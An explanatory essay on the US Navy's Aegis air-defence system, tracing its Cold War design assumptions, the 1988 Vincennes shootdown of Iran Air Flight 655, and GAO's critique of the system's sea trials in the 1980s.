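# Aegis, built for Soviet missile raids at sea, in the crowded Persian Gulf

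## What Aegis does and what happened on 3 July 1988

Aegis is the US Navy system that joins radar, computers, displays and missiles on one ship to detect, track and engage aircraft and missiles. The Navy developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to protect aircraft carriers from massed Soviet missile attack in the open ocean, where civilian aircraft are few. The first cruiser to carry it, USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983. On 3 July 1988 a sister ship, USS Vincennes, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its captain fired two missiles at an aircraft that his crew had reported as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

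Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, had the ship's data tapes. They recorded the radar's measurements second by second and the buttons most console operators pressed, but not those pressed at the captain's station. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), he concluded that Aegis had functioned as designed that morning and that a captain relying on its data alone might not have fired. Much of the trouble therefore arose between the radar's measurements and the decision to fire, and finding it requires knowing how Aegis processes information about an aircraft.

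### From first echo to missile

SPY-1, the radar at the centre of Aegis, can automatically find an aircraft that has taken off from a coastal airfield some 50 miles from the cruiser. It has four fixed antenna faces and steers its beams electronically, so it can search the sky, track what it has already found and guide missiles at the same time. The U.S. Navy fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System*, last updated in 2021, gives its capacity as more than 100 targets. Vincennes carried an early version, SPY-1A.

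Computers then join the successive echoes into a track, the running record of one object's position, course, speed, height and assigned identity. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-engineering command, describes this step as merging data from several sensors into a single file. Nearby ships share tracks over a radio data link, and when two ships track the same aircraft, the computers keep one number for it. Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the number 4474, then automatically switched to 4131, the number from the frigate USS Sides. One later account of the crew's errors depends on that change.

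A track shows an aircraft's position and movement but not its type. U.S. Department of Defense investigators found that radar operators aboard Vincennes could not even tell a large contact from a small one, so an Airbus and a fighter a third of its length looked alike to them.

In Aegis, a track's identity is a label that either an operator or a rule has to attach. The Navy calls these rules doctrine statements. A crew loads them into Aegis, which then labels, queries, reports or engages any track that meets their conditions. One statement active in Vincennes sent an electronic identification query every minute to tracks more than five miles away. Another applied the label "assumed enemy", meaning possibly hostile, to any unidentified track beyond 30 miles that flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Flight 655 never came near that altitude or speed; it was at 13,500 feet and 383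 knots when the missiles reached it. An operator entered the same label at his console as the aircraft crossed the coast, because standing orders for the American force in the Gulf made every track originating in Iran an assumed enemy.

People also decide what to do about the track. They work in the combat information centre, a darkened room of consoles where the captain of Vincennes and his air-warfare adviser sat facing large screens that showed a map of the area. Each track appeared on the map as a symbol with a line showing its course and speed, and an operator could type a short tag beside it. On 3 July an operator typed "F-14". The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so someone had to read the figures from a small panel at his own console and report them over an internal voice circuit. The captain habitually relied on these spoken reports for his numbers.

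After the captain turns the firing key, the crew and computers share the remaining steps. Aboard Vincennes, one officer selected the missile. Another operator requested an illuminator, the radar that lights up a target so that the missile can home on the reflection. The system assigned one, and he pressed a button to authorise firing. The first missile launched seventeen seconds after the captain turned the key. The system then guided the missiles to the aircraft without further human input and sent the crew a message reporting a probable kill.

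Official and semi-official descriptions differ in how much of this they attribute to the machine. The fact sheet describes Aegis as automated and as a total weapon system "from detection to kill". *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (2020), an article in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's technical journal, assigns both identification and the decision to engage to "control components". A Navy training text, *AN/SPY-1 Radar System*, calls the command-and-decision part "a manned computer and display complex", which is closer to the practice of 1988.

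In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft ..." and that this judgment was left to people. The remark was convenient, since Crowe was defending the ship and the system in the same document, but it is also accurate, as the finding about contact size shows. It does not settle how good the clues were that people had to judge from.

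### IFF, clutter and the radar horizon

The main clue to an aircraft's identity was IFF ("identification, friend or foe"), a radio query that the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Modes I and II are military. Mode III is shared with civil aviation, and an associated reply, Mode C, gives the aircraft's height. Mode IV is encrypted, so a correct answer marks a friend. The tower at Bandar Abbas had given Flight 655 the Mode III code 6760, and its Airbus had been built without Mode II equipment.

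None of these replies can prove that an aircraft is a harmless neutral. U.S. Department of Defense investigators noted that Iranian military aircraft had used Modes I, II and III and at times flew along the civil air routes, while airliners sometimes changed codes as they crossed the Gulf. A civil code could therefore come from an airliner or from a fighter pretending to be one. In an exercise off the Philippines that May, the crew of Vincennes had sorted friendly from hostile aircraft mainly by Mode IV. That method works when every aircraft that matters is either friendly or hostile, but an Iranian airliner would fail the Mode IV check just as an Iranian fighter would.

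Land makes aircraft harder to detect by radar because hills and buildings also return echoes, called clutter, which can hide an aircraft flying low over a coast. Radars commonly suppress echoes that show no movement towards or away from them, but this may also remove an aircraft flying across the beam. Vincennes had such a filter set to cover ranges out to 64 nautical miles. Clutter did not hide Flight 655, which SPY-1 picked up at 900 feet, practically over the runway.

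The curve of the earth sets another limit. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a low object stays hidden until it rises above the horizon or comes closer. With the distance in nautical miles and both heights in feet, the usual approximation is:

distance ≈ 1.23 × (√antenna height + √target height)

The factor 1.23 already allows for the slight bending of radar waves in ordinary air. For an antenna 64 feet up, the example height in the Navy training text *Antenna Height And Speed*, and an aircraft at 900 feet, the square roots are 8 and 30, and 1.23 times 38 is about 47 miles. Vincennes first recorded the airliner at 47 miles and 900 feet, but 64 feet is a textbook figure, so the match is partly luck. For a missile skimming the sea at 25 feet, the same calculation gives 16 miles, which the missile would cover in a little over a minute and a half at 600 knots.

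Layers of air near the sea sometimes bend radar waves along the surface and carry them much farther than the formula predicts, an effect called ducting. By the formula, a transponder 25 feet up on a parked aircraft should also be out of reach beyond 16 miles. But U.S. Department of Defense investigators found that on 3 July a strong duct reached up to about 485 feet, with a shallower one inside it, and that both greatly extended the range of the ship's radar and IFF equipment.

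One operator had a separate IFF panel that accepted replies only from a chosen area, and that area did not move with the aircraft he had selected. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while Flight 655 flew towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that during that time a military aircraft on the ground could have replied in Mode II with code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. This probably explains the most damaging signal of the day, though nobody ever confirmed its source. The main computer, which tied each reply to a numbered track, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

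### The shootdown

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian Revolutionary Guard boats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz, and one fired a burst towards a helicopter from Vincennes. In *The Fog of War*, a short history, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical command, judges that the burst was probably a warning. Captain William Rogers took Vincennes towards the boats at high speed, accompanied by the frigate Elmer Montgomery, and crossed into Iranian territorial waters. When two boats turned towards the ships, he asked for permission to engage, received it and opened fire. Four minutes later, at 10:17 local time, Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Its route to Dubai passed over the gun battle. On Vincennes, a forward gun jammed, and the ship turned hard to bring the after gun to bear, throwing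 books and loose equipment across the combat information centre.

The airliner climbed normally inside its assigned corridor, a little over three miles from the centreline. The U.S. Department of Defense counted five American radio warnings to it on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one, while Cox counted seven and three. The airliner did not answer. Fogarty thought that the pilots, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, were probably not listening to the civil distress channel. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, found that only one request was specifically coded for this aircraft and that Vincennes could not hear its exchanges with controllers. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles struck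 the Airbus eight miles from the ship. ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992) includes a resolution in which the agency's council deplored the loss of 290 lives and attributed it to events and "errors in identification of the aircraft".

The crew identified the aircraft as an F-14 and, in about the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, told him that it was descending. The ship's recordings contradict both reports, showing a continuous climb and the civil code 6760. No one has fully explained the report of a descent. The U.S. Department of Defense investigators suggested that an operator under stress had distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, or had read out range as height. Cox instead attributes it to a mix-up over track numbers. In his account, Rogers asked about track 4474, the airliner's discarded number, which by then belonged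 to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. Fogarty did not make that connection, but his timeline partly supports it. It puts track 4474 about 110 miles away at 448 knots, and two of the crew remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots when it was flying at about 380.

Fogarty also identified problems beyond the crew's actions. He wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft "were designed primarily for the open ocean environment", and that its weapons could reach further, and often react faster, than its sensors could evaluate. Civil air routes covered at least half of the navigable Gulf, and in a single week that July some 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre alone. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Crowe granted that the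 advantages of Aegis could shrink badly near an airfield on land, but he blamed geography rather than the system. Engineers design a system with some geography in mind, however, so the question remains what they had assumed about the density of threats, the time to react and the identity of unknown aircraft when they designed Aegis.

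## The Soviet missile raid that Aegis was designed to stop

In May 1957 the US Navy asked the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which had led much of the work on its existing anti-aircraft missiles, how a fleet could defend itself against the air attacks expected in about 1970. The study took six months. *TYPHON*, a 1992 history by Gussow and Prettyman, who both worked on the weapon that followed, says the Navy was worried about Soviet nuclear weapons and about fast aircraft that would carry supersonic anti-ship missiles and jam the defenders' radars. Much of this was still a forecast. The Tu-22 Blinder, a supersonic Soviet bomber able to carry such a missile, entered service in 1963, and the more capable Backfire only by 1975, according to *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, a Naval War College study (Hayes and Smith, 1994).

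Missiles suited a country that could not match the US Navy ship for ship. Tokarev (2014) writes in *Kamikazes* that a continental power can either build a balanced fleet and look for a decisive battle, or take an "asymmetrical approach" and build an unbalanced fleet that only has to keep the enemy from controlling the sea. In the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a declassified forecast from the 1970s, American analysts expected the Soviets to keep building submarines and surface ships armed with anti-ship missiles, and the Backfire to strengthen the force significantly. By 1981 they were also worried about the Oscar, a submarine that could fire 24 missiles without surfacing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* lists the range of those missiles as about 450 kilometres. The Navy's Aegis office assumed that the Soviets would use these forces together,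 and wrote in Naval Sea Systems Command's *Foreword* to a 1981 journal issue that the Soviets had built a "coordinated composite force".

Estimates of the size of a raid vary widely, perhaps because the writers had different warheads in mind. In a Soviet text that the CIA (1975) circulated in translation, the writer calls for the greatest possible force in the first strike at sea but allots only two or three nuclear missiles to each carrier. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the former Soviet naval officer Tokarev wrote that the Soviets planned to send 100 missile-armed bombers against one carrier group and expected to lose half of them. Australian Aviation's *In Defence of the Fleet* (1983) is a fictional account of a smaller attack by 18 Backfire bombers with two missiles each, a group of missile cruisers and a nuclear submarine. The bombers alone bring 36 missiles,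 a convenient number for working out what a defending ship could do.

American commanders hoped to kill the bombers before they launched their missiles. *The Kamikaze Throughline* (Pitrof, 2025) traces this preference for fighting as far out as possible to the Navy's early failures against Japanese suicide pilots. Fighters and radar aircraft formed the outer layer, and ships' missiles had to stop whatever got through.

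### From Typhon to USS Ticonderoga

In 1957 the Navy had three anti-aircraft missiles for its ships: Talos, Terrier and Tartar. Engineers had already doubled the range of Talos and quadrupled that of Terrier, but the radars had not improved as much. Under bad conditions, a ship could take several minutes to fire at a target after detecting it. Each target also needed its own fire-control radar, and the ships had no room for more.

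The laboratory designed Typhon to stop these raids. A single computer-controlled radar with electronically steered beams would search for targets, track them and guide missiles to them. A long-range missile would hit bombers and jamming aircraft up to 200 nautical miles away. A medium-range missile would cover the inner 40 miles against low-flying missiles and mass attacks from submarines, with a reaction time of ten seconds and a launch every ten seconds after that.

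The technology of the day was not good enough for Typhon. The prototype radar alone needed 3,400 high-power amplifier tubes. The Navy gave up the first Typhon cruiser in 1962 and spent the money on repairing older missile systems, and the whole programme ended in November 1963. (Flanagan and Sweet's *AEGIS*, a 1981 article from the same laboratory, dates the cancellation to 1962, which seems to refer to the cruiser rather than the programme.) When engineers tried the prototype radar at sea, aboard the trials ship Norton Sound in 1965 and 1966, it broke down often and could not detect targets far enough away.

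The threat remained, so in 1963 the Navy issued a requirement for an Advanced Surface Missile System. Seven industrial teams offered designs, and in 1965 a group under a recalled admiral, Frederic Withington, combined their ideas into a baseline design that Flanagan and Sweet describe as substantially the system later installed in Ticonderoga. The Pentagon then held up development to see whether the Navy could share a system with the Army, which was working on the missile later called Patriot, but the two services could not fully share one. In 1969 RCA won the main contract and the project was named Aegis.

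That year a Pentagon paper set measurable thresholds for the new system, and missing one could end the programme. Flanagan and Sweet give five design goals, each with its reason:

- **Fast reaction time**, for fast threats at low altitude.
- **High firepower**, to survive a saturation attack, in which more missiles arrive together than the defender can engage in time.
- **Resistance to jamming and clutter**, so that the system would work in severe natural and man-made conditions.
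- **High availability**, meaning that the system would be ready at once when needed.
- **Area coverage**, so that one ship could defend the task force around it.

In *AEGIS*, Flanagan and Luke (1981) find the same five in the 1959 Typhon requirements. The core of the design case was therefore almost thirty years old when *Vincennes* sailed for the Gulf.

For earlier missiles, the Navy had mostly specified what seemed technically feasible. An official who supplied the Aegis project with intelligence told Hayes and Smith that this time the Navy began with estimates of the future enemy. It used these to set how many targets the system had to track, the range of its radar and of interception, and how much jamming, rain and chaff (drifting metal strips that produce false echoes) it had to work in. The requirements were therefore likely to omit anything the estimates left out.

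The cost of Aegis put the project at risk. In 1971 Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the Navy, asked for a cheaper, scaled-down version. Captain Wayne Meyer, the project manager, replied that his office had already considered one and rejected it. Zumwalt thought about cancelling the project, but in July 1972 a flight of the Navy's own new anti-ship missile, Harpoon, showed how capable such weapons were becoming. He approved a production schedule that November. Congress and the Pentagon then disagreed for years over whether the ship should have nuclear power. In 1975 they agreed to put Aegis on an existing destroyer design driven by gas turbines. *Opportunities for Improving Management of the Navy's Aegis Cruiser Program* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, put the cost of each cruiser above $1 billion. Ticonderoga joined the fleet in January 1983, before an argument began over whether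 tests had shown that Aegis could meet the threat.

### Why older ships ran out of illuminators

A ship of the early 1960s found aircraft with a search radar, then pointed a separate, mechanically aimed radar, called an illuminator, at each target. The illuminator had to stay on its target from the launch of the defending missile until the interception, so it could handle only one attacker at a time.

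Aegis kept an idea proposed by Typhon's designers, which was to split the missile's flight into two phases. For most of the flight, the ship tracks the target and sends steering commands to the missile. The missile needs an illuminator only for final homing, so each illuminator can support several missiles in the air as long as they do not all arrive at once.

The ten-second reaction and launch intervals below come from the Typhon requirements, and the other numbers are illustrative. The 36 attackers fly together at 1,200 knots, and the ship detects them 50 nautical miles away.

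| Illustrative figure | Older ship | Aegis ship |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time from detection to impact | 150 s | 150 s |
| Time from detection to first launch | 50 s | 10 s |
| Flight time of a defending missile | 40 s | 40 s |
| Time each missile occupies an illuminator | 40 s | 10 s |
| Illuminators | 4 | 4 |
| Launchers, each firing every 10 s | 2 | 2 |
| **Attackers engaged before impact** | **8** | **22** |

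The older ship first fires 50 seconds after detection. Its illuminators come free 40 seconds later and it fires again, but a third round would still be in flight when the raid arrived. Two rounds with four illuminators make eight engagements. (The launchers need an extra ten seconds to get four missiles away, which does not change the count.)

The Aegis ship fires from both launchers every ten seconds, starting at 10 seconds. The last useful launch is at 110 seconds, because a later missile could not finish its flight in time. Each launcher therefore fires 11 times, for a total of 22 engagements. No more than two illuminators are busy at once, so the launchers now set the limit. If the older ship could react in ten seconds but kept its old guidance, it would manage 12 engagements in three rounds. Of the 14 engagements Aegis adds over the older ship, four therefore come from faster reaction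 and ten from freeing the illuminators.

The example overstates the performance of both ships by assuming that every shot hits. It also slightly understates the older ship's performance, because real interceptor flights become shorter as the raid approaches and would free its illuminators sooner. A missile skimming the waves would be harder for either ship to stop. If it first appeared at the 16-mile horizon and flew at 1,200 knots, it would arrive in 48 seconds, before the older ship had fired.

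Fourteen attackers still get past the Aegis ship. A second cruiser could engage them if the two ships did not waste missiles on the same targets, and every bomber that the fighters shot down early would remove two missiles from the raid. Hayes and Smith report that Meyer came to see the Aegis ship mainly as a command centre for the whole carrier group and only secondarily as an escort with missiles, and these figures give his view some support.

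### Letting the system fire by itself

Air defence was one of the first kinds of combat the American military began to automate. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces this automation to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to fear of atomic bombers. In 1981 Flanagan and Luke wrote that the Aegis radar allowed engagements to run from detection to interception "without operator intervention".

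Doctrine statements make this possible. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a naval officer's paper for the Naval War College, lists what these if-then rules can test:

- position, including range, bearing and height
- motion, including course, speed and whether the track is closing
- assigned identity
- the reply to an IFF query
- whether the object is in the air, on the surface or under water

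One hypothetical rule for a carrier group in the mid-Atlantic is to engage any air track within 60 miles that is closing faster than 600 knots and has given no friendly IFF reply. The crew writes such rules before a deployment, based on what it knows about likely threats, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region.

In the worked example, the Aegis ship loses two engagements for every ten seconds an officer spends considering the first launch, so a 30-second delay would reduce the total from 22 to 16. The officer would probably learn little in that time, since nearly everything fast and inbound over an empty ocean during a war would be an attacker. The main exception was the carrier's own aircraft. A carrier had about 100, roughly a third of them assigned to air defence, and some would be flying home through the area the ship's missiles covered. The encrypted Mode IV reply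 was supposed to protect them.

Even so, Montgomery writes that the Navy's normal practice is to require a person to step in before firing, with a keyed switch that disables the launchers. Some of the Aegis operators she interviewed distrusted the more automatic mode, partly because they did not fully understand how its rules interacted and partly because rough air and coastal clutter can make a radar show contacts that do not exist.

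### When firing has the lower expected loss

A simple calculation shows what the open ocean did for this reasoning. Let p be the chance that a contact is attacking, M the loss from not firing at an attacker, and F the loss from firing at a harmless aircraft. Leaving aside the cost of the missile, firing does damage only if the contact is harmless, and holding fire only if it is hostile:

expected loss from firing = (1 − p) × F

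expected loss from holding fire = p × M

Firing is better when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M. Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), and therefore:

**p > F / (F + M)**

Suppose a missile reaching a carrier would kill 2,700 people and a mistaken shot would kill 300. Firing is then expected to kill fewer people than holding fire if the chance that a contact is an attacker exceeds 300 divided by 3,000, or 10 per cent. If nine in ten fast, closing contacts without a friendly reply are attackers, the chance is already 90 per cent before the captain has examined any particular track.

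M is arguably too high, because other defences might still stop a missile that one ship ignores. If they would stop two out of three, M falls to 900 and the threshold rises to 25 per cent. This doesn't change the decision in mid-ocean, but it could near a coast with regular air traffic, where p might well lie between the old threshold and the new one.

The formula also leaves out the option to wait. Waiting another half-minute is worthwhile if it could move p across the threshold and the ship could still defend itself afterwards. In a raid of 36 missiles, the ship would lose six engagements by waiting, and the delay is unlikely to change the decision. But if the only target is an aircraft that may be an airliner, the delay could change the decision, and the ship has no other targets to engage in the meantime.

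The Army's Patriot missile, which the Pentagon had once hoped to combine with Aegis, later showed how much results depend on air traffic. According to Montgomery, Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 had learned to trust the software, as a heavy missile attack would require. In the first 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, and a Pentagon review put the ratio at 4,000 friendly to one enemy. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which caused coalition casualties. Poor Mode IV performance was among the causes.

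Starting from odds of 1 to 4,000, a crew with a 10 per cent threshold (odds of 1 to 9) would need evidence about 440 times more likely to come from an attacker than from a friend. The starting odds describe the traffic as a whole. Good tracking could supply much of the evidence needed, because a ballistic missile does not normally fly like an aircraft. But in 2003 the system was classifying some friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, so the evidence was much weaker than it looked on the screen.

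### What the designers assumed

Much of the scenario that Aegis was designed for is on record, but the parts that matter most near a populated coast are mostly inferred from what the designers did and did not discuss.

| Subject | Assumption in the design case | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of contacts | Many attackers arrive together | Documented | Flanagan and Sweet list saturation attack as the reason for high firepower |
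| Kind of contact | Fast missiles, high and low, some hard to see on radar, with heavy jamming | Documented | The threat description in Flanagan and Sweet |
| Warning distance | Bombers engaged far out, missiles closer in | Documented for Typhon, inferred for Aegis | The 200-mile and 40-mile missiles in Gussow and Prettyman |
| Default identity | A fast inbound contact that does not answer as a friend is an enemy | Inferred | The wartime raid and the value of automatic engagement |
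| Supporting aircraft | Fighters and radar aircraft work ahead of the ships | Documented | Hayes and Smith on the outer layer of defence |
| Land | Usually distant | Inferred | The mission of protecting carriers at sea, though clutter was a design concern |
| Neutral traffic | Sparse enough to leave out | Inferred | Neither 1981 article on Aegis mentions civil aircraft |

Fogarty's 1988 finding about identification tools designed for the open ocean gives the last inference some later support.

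Planners also considered operations near coasts, not just in the middle of the Atlantic. Flanagan and Luke list bombarding shore positions, supporting amphibious landings and escorting merchant convoys among the cruisers' missions. In a foreword the same year, the Aegis office said it expected some missiles to come from land. Pentagon studies during the Carter administration suggested that carriers would be much less likely to survive in places like the Mediterranean and the Norwegian Sea.

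In all these cases, however, a nearby coast means more attackers or more targets. Even the attention to clutter was meant to help the radar find aircraft, not identify them. SPY-1 found Flight 655, but resistance to clutter can't show whether an aircraft is carrying missiles or passengers.

Flanagan and Luke's list also includes the "surveillance and trailing of hostile ships", which is the best evidence that Aegis was not designed only for wartime. A cruiser doing this in peacetime could have Soviet aircraft nearby for days and no right to shoot at them. The Navy plainly expected its captains to manage that, but Flanagan and Luke do not explain how Aegis would help a captain judge what the crew of an unidentified aircraft meant to do.

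## The disputed sea trials of 1983 to 1986

RCA, the main contractor, first ran the Aegis radar on land at Moorestown, New Jersey, where it was tracking live targets by the spring of 1973. That November sailors operated and maintained the system for two days. Engineers then took it apart and flew it to California, and the Navy installed it in Norton Sound, the ship that had carried the unsuccessful Typhon radar in the 1960s. On 16 May 1974 Aegis found, tracked and intercepted two drone aircraft over the Pacific, the second with a direct hit.

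Flanagan and Luke write that Aegis engaged more than 50 targets from Norton Sound over the next six years. They call the success rate "extraordinary" but give no figure, and the laboratory that published their article had worked on Aegis from the beginning. They also write that Aegis intercepted all of the most demanding targets the testers could supply, but for the next decade the testers complained about how few good targets they had.

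In 1977 the Navy opened a second site at Moorestown, a three-storey building in a cornfield with a copy of a warship's superstructure on top. Engineers assembled the system there, using simulators in place of some parts, and trained Ticonderoga's crew. In February 1981 the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, which reports separately from the offices that develop weapons, held a three-day exercise at the site and recommended continued production.

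The test force's main job is the operational test, a trial of a weapon with ordinary crews in conditions meant to resemble combat. Moorestown could provide only part of that because nobody could fire a missile there. GAO noted in 1981 that only a partial Aegis had been to sea. Navy and RCA officials replied that live tracking and simulator-assisted tests had already proved the system capable against existing and foreseeable threats. By then, Congress had included money for the third cruiser, Vincennes, and the fourth in the 1981 budget.

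### Ticonderoga goes to sea

The test force began working with Ticonderoga in 1982, during her sea trials and an air-warfare exercise in port. It concluded that the ship and Aegis had the "potential" to be effective and recommended more testing. In February 1983, a month after she joined the fleet, GAO's *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (1983) reported to Congress that the Navy had not adequately tested Aegis before commissioning her. The Department of Defense acknowledged that the tests would still not have covered some enemy threats by the time she was commissioned.

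The operational test ran from January to September 1983, with dedicated periods at sea in April and September. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) covered it briefly in its first annual report, *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983*. According to the report, the ship carried out numerous simulated engagements against live aircraft and simulated targets, but the Navy's targets "did not fully represent the spectrum of actual threats". DOT&E left all scores out of the report.

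Halfway through the September period, testers found that the radar was not working properly. Ticonderoga returned to port, outside specialists repaired the radar, and the test resumed. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) said this repair made the trial less realistic. Test officials replied that repairs in port were typical of ordinary service. That is reasonable for peacetime, but a ship under attack may not be able to leave for repairs.

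On 1 January 1984, before the Navy had tested Ticonderoga at sea again, the Secretary of Defense approved the first of a new class of Aegis destroyers, according to GAO's follow-up on its earlier advice. Before the next trial, in April, a special Navy engineering unit inspected the ship and repaired several flaws, including a component that had failed in earlier operational tests.

According to a trade-press account of that April, the trials cost $30 million for eight days, and 10 of 11 drones were destroyed. In one attack, four drones came at once. Two were aimed at imaginary ships, a battleship 17 miles from Ticonderoga and an oiler nine miles away. The drone heading for the oiler got through after crossing the beams of several jammers and a heavy cloud of chaff. In an earlier test, according to the same account, the ship had hit only six of 18 targets, and officials blamed poor crew training.

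Outsiders cannot check these trade-press scores against GAO's own hit figures, because GAO removed those figures from the public version of its study. The remaining text does fit an unusually good result in April 1984. GAO wrote that success in engaging targets was "generally consistent" across the cruiser trials except for that one, but the text that follows is deleted. The Pentagon's test director had called the April trial highly successful, so its result was presumably better than those of the other trials at sea, including the later ones. If the figure of six out of 18 is also right, the other trials may have gone much less well.

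| Trial | Where | Targets | Result made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1974 | Norton Sound | 2 drones | 2 intercepted |
| 1974 to about 1980 | Norton Sound | More than 50 | No figure |
| February 1981 | Moorestown | No figure | Test force recommended continued production |
| April and September 1983 | Ticonderoga | Live aircraft, drones and simulated targets | No official figure; the reported 6 of 18 probably belongs here |
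| April 1984 | Ticonderoga | 11 drones, in the trade account | 10 destroyed, in the trade account |
| September 1984 | Ticonderoga, with a newer missile | No figure | Tracking reported as consistent with April |
| June 1986 | Moorestown, with the destroyers' radar | Search, detection and tracking only | No engagements |
| 1986 | Aegis cruisers at sea | Drones | No figure |

Aegis ships also fired missiles in fleet exercises. "Navy Plans Missile-Firing Maneuvers Off Puerto Rico" in the *Los Angeles Times* reports that in April 1985 *Ticonderoga* and her sister ship *Yorktown* were to lead 18 surface ships in manoeuvres that included firing at drones. The Navy ran such exercises mainly for training, and nobody has published scores from them that could fill the gaps in the table.

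### How GAO examined the tests

In June 1987 four members of the House of Representatives asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) whether the Pentagon was testing its weapons properly and reporting the results honestly. Congress had created the Pentagon's test office in 1983 to ensure both, but it had no permanent director until April 1985. The GAO's auditors collected their evidence between September 1987 and March 1988, before the destruction of Flight 655, and published their report in late July 1988, three weeks after it.

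They began with ten major weapons that had reached the decision on full production by the end of fiscal year 1987, and kept six according to how recent they were and how many missions they shared:

- an improved Army scout helicopter
- the Army's Aquila, a small unmanned aircraft
- the conventional Tomahawk cruise missile
- Aegis, as planned for the new DDG-51 destroyers
- an infrared version of the Air Force's Maverick missile
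- LANTIRN, a pair of Air Force pods for navigation and targeting at night

For each weapon, GAO's auditors read test plans and reports, interviewed officials and worked through the same list of questions about planning, execution, realism, analysis and reporting. They recorded a "significant problem" only where it could affect a conclusion about how well the weapon worked. They took their standards from Pentagon directives and compared the enemy in each test with approved intelligence assessments. GAO warned readers against ranking the weapons by the number of problems, since that would favour programmes that kept poor records.

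No DDG-51 existed yet, and its SPY-1D radar would not go to sea until 1990. The Pentagon relied on the cruisers' trials to justify the destroyer, so the auditors had to examine the cruisers too. The auditors' findings are therefore relevant to Vincennes, which carried the same SPY-1A radar as Ticonderoga.

The auditors concluded that operational tests of the six weapons tended to make them look better than they would be in combat. The Aegis tests did better than most on some questions. In four of the six cases the operators were not typical, usually because the service had chosen unusually skilled crews, but the auditors found no such problem with the cruisers. They also did not question whether the Aegis measurements were quantitative and reliable. They objected to what the crews knew in advance, how little the tests strained the equipment, and how much officials concluded from a few firings.

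### What the crews knew before an attack

The test range's safety measures gave the crews information about the coming attack. Before each event that involved jamming, aircraft dropped chaff and then left the area, which indicated roughly when and from where the drones would come. Ships had to stay in certain parts of the range, so drones could approach only from a predictable side. Crews also received intelligence notices before the trials. During the trials they could see partly blacked-out lists of events that still gave the time to within six to eight hours and the types of aircraft that would launch the drones. A crew could work out from the type of aircraft which drone to expect and how it would fly.

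Test officials admitted to GAO that it did not take a "mental magician" to know the direction of an attack. The 1983 trials were the only ones in which the testers made the ship keep its SPY-1 radar off while aircraft laid chaff and launched the drones. Just before the April 1984 tests, someone also told Ticonderoga's commander which sector the targets would come from and how they would be arranged.

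In April 1984, ducting over the sea also made it easier for Ticonderoga to track two low-flying targets. In the earlier example of the wave-skimming missile, a duct that doubled the detection distance would give the ship 96 seconds instead of 48. The Navy's test report gave the range and height at which Ticonderoga detected the target but did not mention the ducting, so a reader could easily have mistaken the range for normal performance.

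If the ship did improve from six hits in 18 to ten in 11, better training is only one possible reason. Between the two trials, the engineers had also repaired the ship, the testers had dropped the rule about switching off the radar, and the commander had received a warning. At least two targets came in under favourable atmospheric conditions. Nobody varied these factors separately, and the public record gives no way to tell how much each contributed.

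The testers answered that warning the crew was irrelevant because Aegis could work "as a fully automatic system without human intervention". The auditors' response is among the deletions. The testers had a point about raids in the open ocean, since a computer that searches in every direction gains little from its crew's guesses. But the Navy normally required a person to step in before firing, and a crew that expects an attack from the north-east in the next few hours will probably do so faster. By this reasoning, the testers also left the crew out of the test, though Aegis relied on people to judge an aircraft's identity.

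They also argued that the range restrictions were unavoidable because they could not measure results properly in the open sea. GAO replied that a system for controlling drones far from land did exist. Using live warheads would make many of the instruments unnecessary, since the destruction of a drone would be fairly good evidence of a hit. Testing in the open sea would have removed the clue from the geometry of the range, but not the clues from the chaff aircraft or the notices.

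### Few targets and no pass mark

The cruisers faced several kinds of target in several tactical situations, with and without jamming. The tests used too few drones to repeat any one situation often enough for valid statistics. The test force reported the results of each set of tests without pointing this out.

A few successes prove little about how often a ship will hit its targets. Suppose a ship faces three targets in the same situation, and one run does not affect the next. A ship that hits only 37 per cent of the time will still hit all three about one time in twenty, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. To rule out a hit rate below 90 per cent with the same confidence, the ship would need 29 hits in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

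Even 10 hits out of 11, all in the same situation, would leave a lot of doubt about the ship's true hit rate. A ship with a rate of 59 per cent would do that well about one time in forty.

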